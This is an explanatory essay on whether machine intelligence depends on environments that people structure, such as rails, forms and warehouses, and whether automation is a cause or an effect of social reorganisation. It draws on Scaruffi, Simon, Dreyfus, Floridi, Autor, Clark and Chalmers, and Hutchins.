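# Whether machine intelligence depends on environments built by people, and whether automation is a cause or an effect

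## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Some writers doubt that machines are intelligent just because they now do much of the work that once took human thought, and they base this doubt on two claims. The dependence claim is that a machine's apparent intelligence comes largely from its structured environment, meaning surroundings that people have arranged so that few things can happen and those few follow known rules. Examples include railway tracks, tax forms and the marked grid of a robotic warehouse. The historical claim is that automation, meaning the transfer of tasks from people to machines, is an effect of a society having already organised itself by rules, not the cause of those rules.

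Piero Scaruffi (2018) combined the two claims in *Intelligence is not Artificial*. He argued that people regulate their surroundings and their own conduct until they behave like machines, and that machines can then replace them. He concluded that superhuman AI is not close, though he did not call it impossible. He thought human-level general AI would take a major revolution in the field. Scaruffi published a first version of the book in 2013 as *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*, so his argument is older than the AI systems that most people now have in mind.

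### Automation without intelligence

A machine can do a job that takes a person thought without doing any thinking itself. Katja Grace (2020) gives three kitchen examples in *Automated intelligence is not AI*. Someone toasting bread at a fire has to watch it, judge how done it is and move it, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right time. A person cleaning an oven looks at the dirt, works out what it is and plans how to remove it, but a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife. A rabbit mould holds that knowledge in its shape, but nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence.

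Grace's explanation is partly about the resources that different methods use. A person who wanted toast without watching it could leave many slices at different distances from the fire and eat the one that came out well. That method takes little thought but wastes a lot of bread, and people in the past could spare thought more easily than bread. Human intelligence is useful for almost anything, so some is usually available, while a tool that fits one problem exactly requires an investment in advance. That investment becomes worthwhile when the same problem keeps coming back.

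Readers of *Automated intelligence is not AI* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about its terms. One held that a toaster replaces mental work but does not automate it, because a machine that automated the work would have to sense the bread and the fire and decide when to turn the slice. Another thought that technology makes most mental work unnecessary rather than automating it, usually by re-engineering the surroundings. A third pointed out that somebody had to think hard to design the rabbit mould, and that a machine that produced such a mould on request would be much harder to dismiss. This report uses "automation" broadly, to cover both the toaster and the machine that senses the bread, without implying that either is intelligent.

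It also depends on what intelligence means. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as the ability to accomplish goals, and note that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a more demanding definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and expressly exclude skill at dealing with one fixed and known environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes their definition as among the closest to a consensus. It suits this report because it makes the dependence claim measurable. A toaster succeeds in only one setting, so it has almost no intelligence in this sense. For a more capable machine, the test is how far its performance drops as its surroundings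 move away from the ones that people prepared for it.

### Three strengths of the dependence claim

People who argue about structured environments often have claims of quite different strength in mind. The weakest is that structure makes tasks easier. Scaruffi writes that a more structured environment is easier for a robot, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But little follows from this about where the skill lies, since a surgeon also does better in a clean, well-lit operating theatre and the skill is still the surgeon's.

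A stronger claim is that structure accounts for most of a machine's success. Scaruffi makes this claim in the preface to his 2016 edition, where he attributes most of the intelligence that machines display to the environments people build for them. The word "most" is a problem because a train journey, for example, needs both the train and the rails, and there is no obvious way to give each a percentage. One can still learn something by loosening the surroundings while keeping the machine the same, then improving the machine while keeping the surroundings the same, and comparing the effects. The result will hold for those machines and surroundings, but perhaps not for others.

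Scaruffi also applies this claim to change over time, saying that better-structured environments, and not better AI, have made so many machines possible. This version is easier to test than a percentage because it depends on what changed in the years before a machine came into use.

The strongest claim is that the machine fails without the structure. In 2018, Scaruffi wrote that no computer could drive in the traffic of Lagos or Tehran, and that none would until those streets were as orderly as California's. One machine that succeeds is enough to refute such a claim, at least for that task. The claim needs a date, and it needs to specify which structure is missing, because even the most chaotic street has a road surface and drivers who share some habits. "Unstructured" therefore always means less structured than somewhere else.

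Each of these claims can be about a machine at work or a machine that is learning. A train needs rails throughout its journey, so it depends on structure while operating. Someone who learns to swim in a pool and later swims in a lake depended on the pool only while learning. The difference matters when a machine fails in a new place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "out-of-distribution failure" for an AI system's failure on inputs, environments or tasks that it did not meet in training. Such a failure may have nothing to do with disorder. A machine trained only on chaotic streets might do badly on a quiet, well-marked one because that street was new to it. A failure therefore supports the dependence claim only if it comes from the loss of order, and not just from the loss of familiarity.

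Who made the structure also matters. People laid the rails, but a robot may rely just as heavily on regularities that nobody arranged, such as objects falling downwards and night following day. One of the LessWrong commenters brought up the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that a thing can have features that serve a purpose it doesn't understand, and that these features can come from either human designers or evolution. If structure of any origin counts, the dependence claim is true of every creature that learns, since there is nothing to learn in a world without regularities. The claim is particular to machines only if the structure has to come from people. Human labour would then limit how fast machines could improve, which is why the claim bears on forecasts at all. Structure that machines build for themselves would not impose this limit.

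### Three things "effect" can mean

Scaruffi calls AI "an effect, not the cause" of a restructuring of society. His book supports at least three readings of that phrase, and each needs different evidence.

On one reading, an earlier reorganisation of work made automation possible. Scaruffi argues that people first turn a job into a mechanical sequence of steps, and then a machine takes over what remains of it. On another reading, economic pressure triggered automation. Firms brought in rules to cut costs, then brought in machines to cut them further. A job can be ready for automation before there is an economic reason to automate it, as Scaruffi's example of a sandwich chain shows. The chain had already reduced sandwich-making to a fixed routine, but when he wrote, a teenager cost less than a robot, so the teenager kept the job.

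The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, separates triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone moves a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the hand's movement is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, since they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor. Dretske was writing about behaviour, but the distinction also applies to automation. In the sandwich shop, a rise in wages could trigger the purchase of a robot. The fixed routine would be the structuring cause, since it would explain why the owner could respond to higher wages by buying one.

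On the remaining reading, people blame the machine for a change that has another source. Scaruffi gives the example of a visa office, where human officials check whether an applicant's story fits the regulations and do not ask whether it is true. People complain of the same experience with algorithms, but no machine is involved here. Scaruffi tells readers to blame the human obsession with structuring the environment, and adds elsewhere in the book that citizens themselves tend to prefer procedures because procedures are predictable.

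This last reading concerns what machines do to society, while the other two concern where machines come from. To test it, one would ask whether the change would have happened without the machine. Machines that took over jobs nobody had reorganised would count against the claim that reorganisation made automation possible. If economic pressure was the trigger, firms should have adopted machines when labour became more expensive or machines became cheaper, and not otherwise.

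Even if automation is an effect, it can also be a cause, because an effect can act back on whatever produced it, which engineers call a feedback loop. Scaruffi himself expects that petrol stations, pumps and payment systems will have to change so that driverless cars can use them, and in that case the car comes before the structure. The claim that automation is "not the cause" therefore needs separate evidence, because proving that every machine grew out of an earlier reorganisation would not show what effects the machines had afterwards.

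Either of the two main claims could also be true while the other is false. Engineers might invent a machine that works only on special roads and then persuade a city to build them. The machine would depend entirely on structure, but it would have caused that structure to be built. Or higher wages alone might lead a firm to buy a robot that can work anywhere. Automation would then be an effect of economic pressure, but the dependence claim would be false of that robot.

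### Terms for AI systems and forecasts

Most current evidence about these claims concerns AI models and AI agents. An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns an input into an output such as a prediction or a piece of text. An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent does this with little or no human oversight.

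Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the training process adjusts it according to a reward. A computer can give the reward automatically when it can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a test. A training environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring used in this training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Both are structured environments as defined above, so a high benchmark score does not by itself show how well a system would do in less orderly surroundings.

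The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an evaluation group, calculates it. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

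A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR makes them self-contained and well specified so that a computer can score them, and describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

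Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at practically every intellectual task. Casper and colleagues give a similar definition, which also covers only cognitive work. A machine could meet either definition and still be bad at physical tasks such as cooking, so evidence about robots and cars bears on superintelligence only indirectly. Many of Scaruffi's examples are of this kind.

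An intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence might arrive quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 description of it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that this loop could run through software alone or also include chip design and manufacturing.

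A common model of the process is dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, t is time, k is a constant and r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is greater than 1, the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the singularity as a feature of the model, since some limit would probably stop the real process first. It also shows that the curve can become vertical only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Scaruffi uses "singularity" more loosely in his subtitle, "Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon", to mean a time when superhuman machines arise and multiply.

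## How can a structured environment replace intelligence?

A structured environment can replace intelligence when its builders have answered in advance a question that someone would otherwise have to work out on the spot. A train driver does not steer, because the engineers who laid the track have already decided where the train will go. *Intelligent Behavior in Structured Environments* (Scaruffi, 2018) builds its argument from cases like this. Most come from travel and everyday errands, and few have much to do with computing.

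### Scaruffi's argument

Scaruffi starts with the example of a bus ride. In some poor countries, a traveller does not know when the bus will come, what the ride will cost, where the bus will stop, or even what it will look like, since it could be a truck or a minivan. The traveller tells the driver where to get off and hopes the driver will remember. In a rich country, the bus displays its destination and stops only at official stops, a machine sells the ticket, and a screen shows the name of each stop. Scaruffi thinks it would be easy to build a robot that could ride the rich country's bus and much harder to build one for the poor country's, where a passenger has far more to work out to make the same kind of journey.

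He makes the same comparison with changing money. At the airport of a Western capital, he had to show his passport, boarding pass and earlier receipts to exchange about three dollars. At the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, he had to guess which of a crowd of money changers were honest, bargain over the rate, check the notes and protect his wallet from pickpockets. The airport procedure was tedious, but it required none of those judgements.

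Scaruffi compares a computer that drives a car to a locomotive. Nobody would say that a locomotive knows which way to take the train, since the rails leave it only one way to go. The 2018 edition adds to the 2016 text a distinction between "driver-less" and "self-driving" vehicles. A "driver-less" vehicle can run without a person because its designers have made sure that only ordinary things happen around it, as with many trains and factory machines. A "self-driving" vehicle would make decisions in extraordinary circumstances, anywhere and at any time, as he thinks human drivers do. This distinction makes the dependence claim easier to test, because a vehicle has to handle extraordinary circumstances to count as self-driving, however well it performs in ordinary ones. But that standard is very high, and many human drivers would not meet it.

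People's behaviour can be structured as well as their surroundings. Instead of explaining the problem, someone who rings an automatic telephone system has to press one key for English, another for customer support and another for the type of problem. The machine can replace the human operator because the caller has already turned the problem into digits. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intermezzo*, describes parallel processes that remove unpredictability from nature and from people. He argues that "machines are not becoming particularly more intelligent" and that, through regulation, "humans become more like machines and therefore machines can replace humans".

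According to Scaruffi, people structure their environments to save themselves effort and money, usually not to help machines. Vague language and behaviour cause misunderstandings, so rules that remove ambiguity make life simpler. Scaruffi (2018), in *Dystopian Quartet 1. Andante*, calls much of the history of civilisation a history of "removing the need for common sense". He uses "common sense" to mean an almost infinite knowledge of ordinary things, like the knowledge a waiter uses to clean a table. Programmers have found it very hard to give machines this knowledge, and he argues that arranging the world so that nobody needs it has been much easier.

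Scaruffi's example of saving money is a sandwich chain whose fixed routine let it hire inexperienced, badly paid workers for a job that once needed skilled cooks. He had already written in *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon* (2013) that automation in most cases comes from "the business plan" rather than the intelligence of machines.

Scaruffi used health care as an example of a field that people had not yet structured. Doctors' notes were on paper and often illegible, so a machine could do very little with them. Once someone has put the records into a database, a machine or a person with little medical knowledge can do something useful with them. But structuring the work may also change the job. Scaruffi's friend Steve Kaufman, a paediatrician, found that more and more of his work consisted of filling in forms and clicking buttons, which a nurse practitioner could do as well.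 Kaufman pointed out that a doctor who never forms a bond with an asthmatic patient may not realise that the patient is suicidal. If the asthma treatment works but the patient dies by suicide, the system still records the case as a success.

This example casts doubt on a common way of measuring automation. If a clinic reduces a consultation to a form and a machine fills it in correctly, the machine has matched the doctor only on the part of the job that the form kept. How much is lost depends on the case. A passenger loses little when a ticket machine replaces a conversation about the fare, but Kaufman's patient could lose a great deal.

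The telephone menu already appears in his February 2013 essay, and the chapter on structured environments barely changed between the June 2016 edition and the expanded edition of April 2018. The argument therefore predates large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and can reply in ordinary language.

### Simon's ant

Other writers had reached parts of this argument independently, some of them decades earlier. The best-known example comes from Herbert Simon's *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which describes an ant making its way home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. A drawing of its path looks irregular and hard to describe. Someone who saw the drawing without a label might take it for the track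 of an expert skier or of a boat sailing upwind among islands.

Simon attributes the complexity of the ant's path to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is, cannot see far ahead and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. He suggests that an engineer could give a small machine a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it cannot cross, and that its path would look much like the ant's. He presents this as an empirical hypothesis, which can be tested by checking whether a few simple properties of the ant account for its behaviour. The complexity of the ant's cells does not affect the test.

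He then replaces "ant" with "man" and proposes that people are also quite simple as behaving systems, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour comes from their surroundings. He limits the claim to thinking, leaving out the rest of the body, and counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. On this view, only a few built-in features limit human thought, and the rest of how people solve problems is learned and can be improved.

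Simon and Scaruffi both warn against inferring a complicated mind from impressive behaviour, but their examples otherwise point in opposite directions. Simon's ant gets home across an irregular beach that nobody has tidied, using very few rules, so a simple mechanism can sometimes cope with disorder. This works because the ant can recover from its mistakes. A bad turn only delays it, and Simon notes that it is easy to trap the ant in long detours. A car cannot safely locate pedestrians by trial and error. Simple machines therefore need structure most where mistakes are serious or cannot be undone, and Scaruffi's examples do not separate the effect of such mistakes from the effect of disorder itself. He did know that simple machines could do a lot, since his 2013 essay mentions Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles and Rodney Brooks's robots, which produced interesting behaviour with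 little or no internal picture of the world.

### Dreyfus and Collins

Some structured environments exist only inside a computer. Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and move simulated blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English. Researchers called such a setting a micro-world, and many hoped to enlarge micro-worlds gradually until they covered everyday life. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this would not work. The blocks formed a closed world, because the programmer had decided beforehand which facts could matter. In everyday life, no list made beforehand will contain everything that could turn out to be relevant. To understand a purchase in a shop, for example, a person may need to know about money, politeness, theft, hunger or the weather.

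Dreyfus's point differs from Scaruffi's, but the two are compatible. Scaruffi explains that a limited machine can spread because people adapt the world to it. Dreyfus explains why researchers could not instead extend such a machine to handle the whole world. If both were right, automation would spread only as far as people were willing to close off parts of their lives.

*The Shape of Actions* (1998), by the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, distinguishes between actions that people can carry out mechanically, by repeating the same movements, and actions whose form has to change with the social situation. A military salute is largely repeatable, but a greeting has to vary, because the same words said in the same tone every morning would soon seem odd or rude. A machine can therefore reproduce nearly everything an onlooker cares about in a salute by copying the movements,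 but it does not learn how to greet people by copying the movements of one greeting.

Collins therefore explains some automation without appealing to changes in the physical surroundings. Machines can take over where people have already chosen to act uniformly, as they do on an assembly line or when following a telephone script. He also stressed that users contribute much to a machine's work without noticing. A pocket calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, but the user knows that nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre. People can easily credit the machine with the whole calculation, even though the user supplied the judgement about what the answer is for.

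### Floridi's enveloping and Autor's environmental control

Enveloping means adapting an environment to what a machine can do. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, took the term from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box in which water and racks clean the dishes without anything like a pair of hands. Factories build envelopes around industrial robots. Floridi argued that the same was happening everywhere, and that drones and driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting around because the places they moved through suited them better. Floridi's *Enveloping the World*, the abstract of a 2013 keynote, adds examples that involve no physical machine. In financial markets, for instance, the relevant data are already in a form that computers can read, so a program can decide and act within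 a fraction of a second.

Floridi distinguishes two aims that AI research has had since the 1950s. He considers it a great success at reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour and a complete failure at producing intelligence itself by non-biological means. When IBM's computer Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he concluded that machines can be "smart without being intelligent". *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2020) describes AI as a divorce between agency, the ability to solve problems successfully, and intelligence. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* connects this with enveloping, which lets a machine succeed without intelligence because people have built an environment where the task does not require any.

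Floridi's claim about enveloping is separate from his denial that machines are intelligent. A machine that did well in places nobody had prepared would count against the claim about enveloping, but Floridi could still say that the machine's agency had improved and that it understood nothing. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures success across a wide range of environments, the same machine would count as highly intelligent. Much of this disagreement is therefore about what "intelligence" should mean, which experiments with robots can't settle.

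The economist David Autor described a similar practice in 2014 without making any such claim about intelligence. He started from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a chair or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules for doing it, and a programmer cannot write down rules that nobody can state. In Autor's view, engineers can get around this through what he called environmental control, changing the surroundings so that the task no longer needs the unstated knowledge, or they can use machine learning to have a computer work out the pattern from examples.

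Environmental control lets robots fit windscreens to new cars on an assembly line, where each car arrives in the same position and condition. If a windscreen later breaks, a technician has to replace it, because removing the broken glass and preparing the frame is slightly different every time. Autor also applied the idea to ordinary cars, which are powerful and reliable but almost useless without smooth, hard surfaces. These hardly exist in nature, so people have paved a large area of land for cars.

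His most detailed example was a warehouse system made by Kiva, a company that Amazon bought in 2012. The robots' only task was to slide under a rack of shelves, lift it slightly, carry it across a level floor and put it down. Software sent empty racks to workers who filled them, and later sent full racks to other workers, using a laser pointer to show them which item to take. Only people touched the goods. The designers had collected nearly all the awkward handling at two points and left everything in between so simple that a motorised cart could do it, instead of automating the warehouse worker's job as it stood.

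The Kiva warehouse also shows a weakness in Scaruffi's account of the sandwich chain. He wrote that robots were already more than intelligent enough to make the sandwiches and that only their price kept them from being used. But a fixed routine only determines the order of the steps, and tomatoes still vary in shape. Kiva's warehouses were among the most orderly workplaces in the world, yet at the time Autor knew of no robot that could pick the goods off the shelves at a reasonable cost. An employer can write a complete procedure for a job and still depend on the worker's eyes and fingers, because many of the objects remain irregular.

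Autor and Scaruffi also differ over who creates the structure and why. Autor's warehouse engineers rearranged the work because they wanted to use robots, while Scaruffi's sandwich shop owner did so to save on wages, with the robot as an afterthought. A machine may benefit equally from both arrangements, but only the sandwich shop fits the historical claim that automation follows an earlier reorganisation. Floridi is closer to Autor, warning that technologies may force people to adjust to them because that is the best, or even the only, way to make things work.

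### Counting situations

Rules can help a simple machine a great deal by reducing the number of situations it must handle. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts matter to someone catching a bus, such as whether it is late, whether the stop has moved and whether the driver can give change. If these facts are independent, each one doubles the number of possible situations, giving 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the bus company's rules fix fifteen of the facts, only 2⁵, or 32, situations remain. An engineer could write and test a response for each of the 32 by hand, but not for each of a million.

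The rules settle three quarters of the facts, but they leave only one in 32,768 of the possible situations. This may be why a machine can seem hopeless in one place and nearly perfect in another that people see as similar.

The rules also have to hold. If each of the fifteen holds on 99% of journeys, and they fail independently, all fifteen hold on only 0.99¹⁵ of journeys, or about 86%. Roughly one journey in seven then falls outside the 32 situations the engineer prepared for. If each rule holds on 99.9% of journeys, only about one in 67 does. A machine of this kind needs strict enforcement as well as good rules, which fits Scaruffi's observation that structured environments rely on ever stricter rules.

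However, a machine needs a million instructions only if every combination of facts requires its own. In many tasks, one short rule for each fact is enough, so twenty rules cover a million situations. This works if, for example, the right response to a late bus is always to wait, and the right response to a moved stop is always to walk to the new one. Simon's imagined machine follows rules like these, since it goes round a pebble the same way whatever else is true of the beach. The number of rules becomes unmanageable only when the facts interact, so that the right response to one depends on many of the others.

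A machine that learns from examples can avoid much of the burden even when nobody knows the rules. In one of the simplest methods, the machine gives each of the twenty facts a weight, adds up the weights of those that are true, and acts if the total passes a threshold. It has only 21 numbers to learn. If the right answers follow this kind of pattern, a few hundred examples may be enough to set the numbers well, even though they cover fewer than one in a thousand of the possible situations. Larger models can learn patterns in which the facts interact, but they usually need more examples.

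Learning only works if there is a pattern to find. If someone had decided the right answer for each situation by tossing a coin, a machine that had seen every situation except one would still have to guess the last. With learning, the situations no longer have to be few, as long as they follow a pattern. That pattern may come from people, as when traffic rules make drivers predictable on some streets, or from nature, as when the laws of physics make a falling cup predictable on any street.

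### Does the argument apply to machines that learn?

Most of Scaruffi's examples fit machines that follow instructions, and the telephone menu is the most dated of them. Callers had to reduce their requests to digits, whereas Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT in ordinary English to summarise *The Divine Comedy* in 50 words. The answer was too long and, in his view, put the poem in the wrong genre, but he judged it better than a mediocre student's work. People still adapt to systems like ChatGPT, and Floridi recommends teaching students how to word their requests and check the results. But wording a request carefully is a much smaller adjustment than pressing 1 for English, and people do it for human listeners as well.

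The order of events in the medical example may change too. Scaruffi expected people to turn doctors' notes into a database before a machine could use them. A language model can work with free-text notes, as long as they are digital, and can produce the structure itself by filling in the database fields. This does not answer Kaufman's objection, because the notes will not include what the doctor never noticed.

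Autor's views changed as machine learning improved. In 2014 he called its results inconsistent and doubted that a computer could learn what a chair is from pictures, since being a chair depends on what the object is for. By 2022 he wrote that AI could learn to identify chairs with high accuracy, and that computers were no longer limited to tasks whose rules people could state. He now found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. Environmental control, one of his two ways around Polanyi's problem, had become only one option among several.

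In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that a neural network could learn without a list of facts, but he thought it would generalise as people do only if it shared much of human life, perhaps including human needs and a similar body. Collins held that no computer would become fully fluent in a language without being part of the society that speaks it. ChatGPT's summary of Dante challenges both views, because the system had no body and no place in Italian society but still picked out roughly what a human reader would have found important. Dreyfus and Collins could reply that a summary is a modest test and that the model's training text already contains many human judgements about what matters.

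That reply changes the dependence claim, because the structure is now in the training rather than in the machine's surroundings. Scaruffi had already made this argument by 2016. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, depends "in an essential way on human expertise", because people have to prepare the examples. A network could learn the board game Go from thousands of recorded games between experts, but he thought it could not learn to search the sea for the wreckage of a missing airliner, because there were not thousands of pictures of such wreckage to learn from. People, by contrast, can recognise a piece of an aircraft after seeing a few whole ones.

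Simon treated memory as part of the environment. By that definition, everything a model has learned from human writing could count as environment, leaving only a fairly simple learning procedure as the machine itself. This would make it almost impossible to refute the claim that machine intelligence depends on environments built by people. But Simon was writing about people, and by the same definition a surgeon's years of training are part of the environment, leaving only a small remainder that belongs to the surgeon. Anyone who argues that what a machine has learned is not its own ability needs to explain why the same is not true of human experts.

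Floridi's reason is that language models work with the form of a text, not its meaning. He describes them as fragile and prone to sudden, complete failure. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it gave a foolish answer, although the question contains the name. He adds that such errors tend not to last, because the systems keep learning from them. One model's mistake in early 2023 is poor evidence about later models. It also doesn't show that the model depends on structure, because the question was short, clear and orderly.

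Learned models can fail even in orderly surroundings. Scaruffi discusses a 2013 experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made changes to photographs that were too small for a person to see, and a neural network then misclassified the pictures. When a train leaves its route because the rails end, anyone nearby can see why, but an observer could not have seen what caused the network's errors. Clear lane markings and strict rules remove the kinds of disorder that trouble people, but these may not be the kinds that cause errors in a machine that has learned its own way of telling things apart.

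## Do people depend on built environments as much as machines do?

People rely on built environments too. An accountant would get little done without paper, software and a tax code, and a commuter needs a timetable, street signs and a clock to arrive on time. Nobody concludes from this that accountants and commuters lack intelligence, so it is hard to see why the same reliance should count against machines.

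Scaruffi grants that people depend on built environments too. He writes that what succeeds on the rich country's bus is "you plus the structured environment". He also says that people have "transferred" intelligence from the brain to their surroundings, and that he can write, teach and travel whether or not his mind is sharp that day. Applying the claim to both people and machines is consistent, but it means that dependence alone cannot distinguish them.

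### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some things people rely on are parts of their minds. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers hold that if people would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, they should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

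Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written down 51st Street, he would have gone there instead, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

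One objection is that Otto's real mind may be only what he can bring to any situation, since somebody could take his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that sleep and drink also interrupt ordinary memory, and that what matters is whether the information is usually there when the person needs it. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he consults it constantly, can get at its contents easily and trusts them without checking. In 1998 they thought the internet would not meet these conditions for most people.

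The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made a different objection, that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. They also argued that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas marks on paper have only the meaning people give them.

The dispute about machines can be addressed without settling this one. If Otto's notebook counts as part of Otto, a map that a robot always carries and uses could count as part of the robot. If the notebook does not count, much of what people achieve depends on more than their brains. Simon's view of memory also applies equally to people and machines, but Clark and Chalmers suspect that it leaves a mind "too small for most people's tastes".

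Otto does differ from a locomotive in one respect, because he wrote the notebook himself and accepted what he wrote. Clark and Chalmers mention this as a fourth feature of his case but doubt that belief requires it.

### Navigation by a crew

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied how people think at work, treated the crew rather than the individual as his unit of analysis. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he observed navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on either side of the ship pointed sights at landmarks and read each one's bearing, or direction in degrees. They telephoned the bearings to a recorder, who logged them. A plotter then drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position. The plotter estimated where the ship would be next, the team chose new landmarks, and they repeated the process.

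No member of the team did the whole computation, and the instruments made each step simpler. The chart turned a trigonometry problem into drawing lines with a ruler. Speed was also easy to calculate if the crew fixed the position every three minutes. The plotter could measure the distance travelled in yards and drop two zeros to get the speed in knots, so 1,200 yards meant 12 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour.

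People have stood in for a computer. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, retells Herbert Simon's story of the first run of Logic Theorist, an early AI program that proved theorems. The electronic computer had not arrived by January 1956, so Simon and his colleague Allen Newell gave cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine or supplied the contents of one piece of memory when called on. The group, whose youngest member was nine, proved the theorems. As with the ship, we can infer little about the ability of any one part from the ability of the whole.

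### Builders and users

Hardly any individual helped build these structures, although humanity as a whole did build them. This qualifies the obvious objection that people built them and can cope when they fail, while machines only use them. Shalizi quotes the historian Jacques Barzun on the alphabet, which "millions learn" although they "could never have invented it". Barzun also noted that Charlemagne, an intelligent man by any standard, never learned it. An ordinary reader uses the alphabet much as a train uses rails, having had no part in making it.

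Barzun thought that only intelligent people could rebuild such a tradition if something destroyed it. This version of the rejoinder is better because it concerns what a group could do rather than who happens to have done it. But it compares all of humanity with one machine. A fair comparison would be with what many machines could build together, which could change from year to year.

Scaruffi says that when the Paris metro is on strike and there are no taxis, most Parisians still get to their appointments, but most American tourists do not. He also says that Iranians cross wide boulevards through traffic that doesn't stop, while Western visitors spend hours working out how. These anecdotes suggest that coping depends heavily on experience, since the tourists are presumably no less intelligent than the Parisians. The tourists have not learned the habits of the place, which is also a common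 reason for machines to fail.

Hutchins saw a more serious failure when the ship lost power while entering harbour and the gyrocompass that gave true bearings stopped working. The crew had to use a magnetic compass and correct every reading by arithmetic. At first they were disorganised and made mistakes. As each person adjusted to what the others were doing, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the calculation that no one had planned as a whole.

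This is good evidence that people can recover from losing a support they normally depend on, though the sailors still had their charts, their training and each other. People cope, but unevenly and often slowly. They also tend to fail safely, an advantage that success rates can hide. For example, the stranded tourist may miss the appointment but will probably avoid walking into the river.

### Social machines

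If the crew is the right unit for navigation, a platform and its users may be the right unit for some AI. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) defines a social machine as a machine in which some components are people. Assembly lines and bureaucracies qualify, but the paper focuses mainly on online platforms.

The simplest case Cristianini and colleagues give is the ESP game, which shows the same picture to two strangers. The players cannot communicate, and they score if they type the same word. Their best strategy is to type the word most people would choose, so the game produces accurate labels for pictures while the players are only trying to win. Cristianini and colleagues report that, in experiments, the game showed that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. A video site's recommendations work in a similar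 way. The software does not need to understand the videos because it can use the choices of millions of viewers, whose goals may be quite different from the site's. Cristianini and colleagues place the intelligence of such a system "in the interaction of all the components".

Their standard for intelligence is low, however. A system qualifies if it makes its own informed choices and reaches a goal more often than it would by choosing at random. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier version of the argument by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, gives a thermostat as a simple example of an autonomous agent, though under Legg and Hutter's definition a thermostat would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

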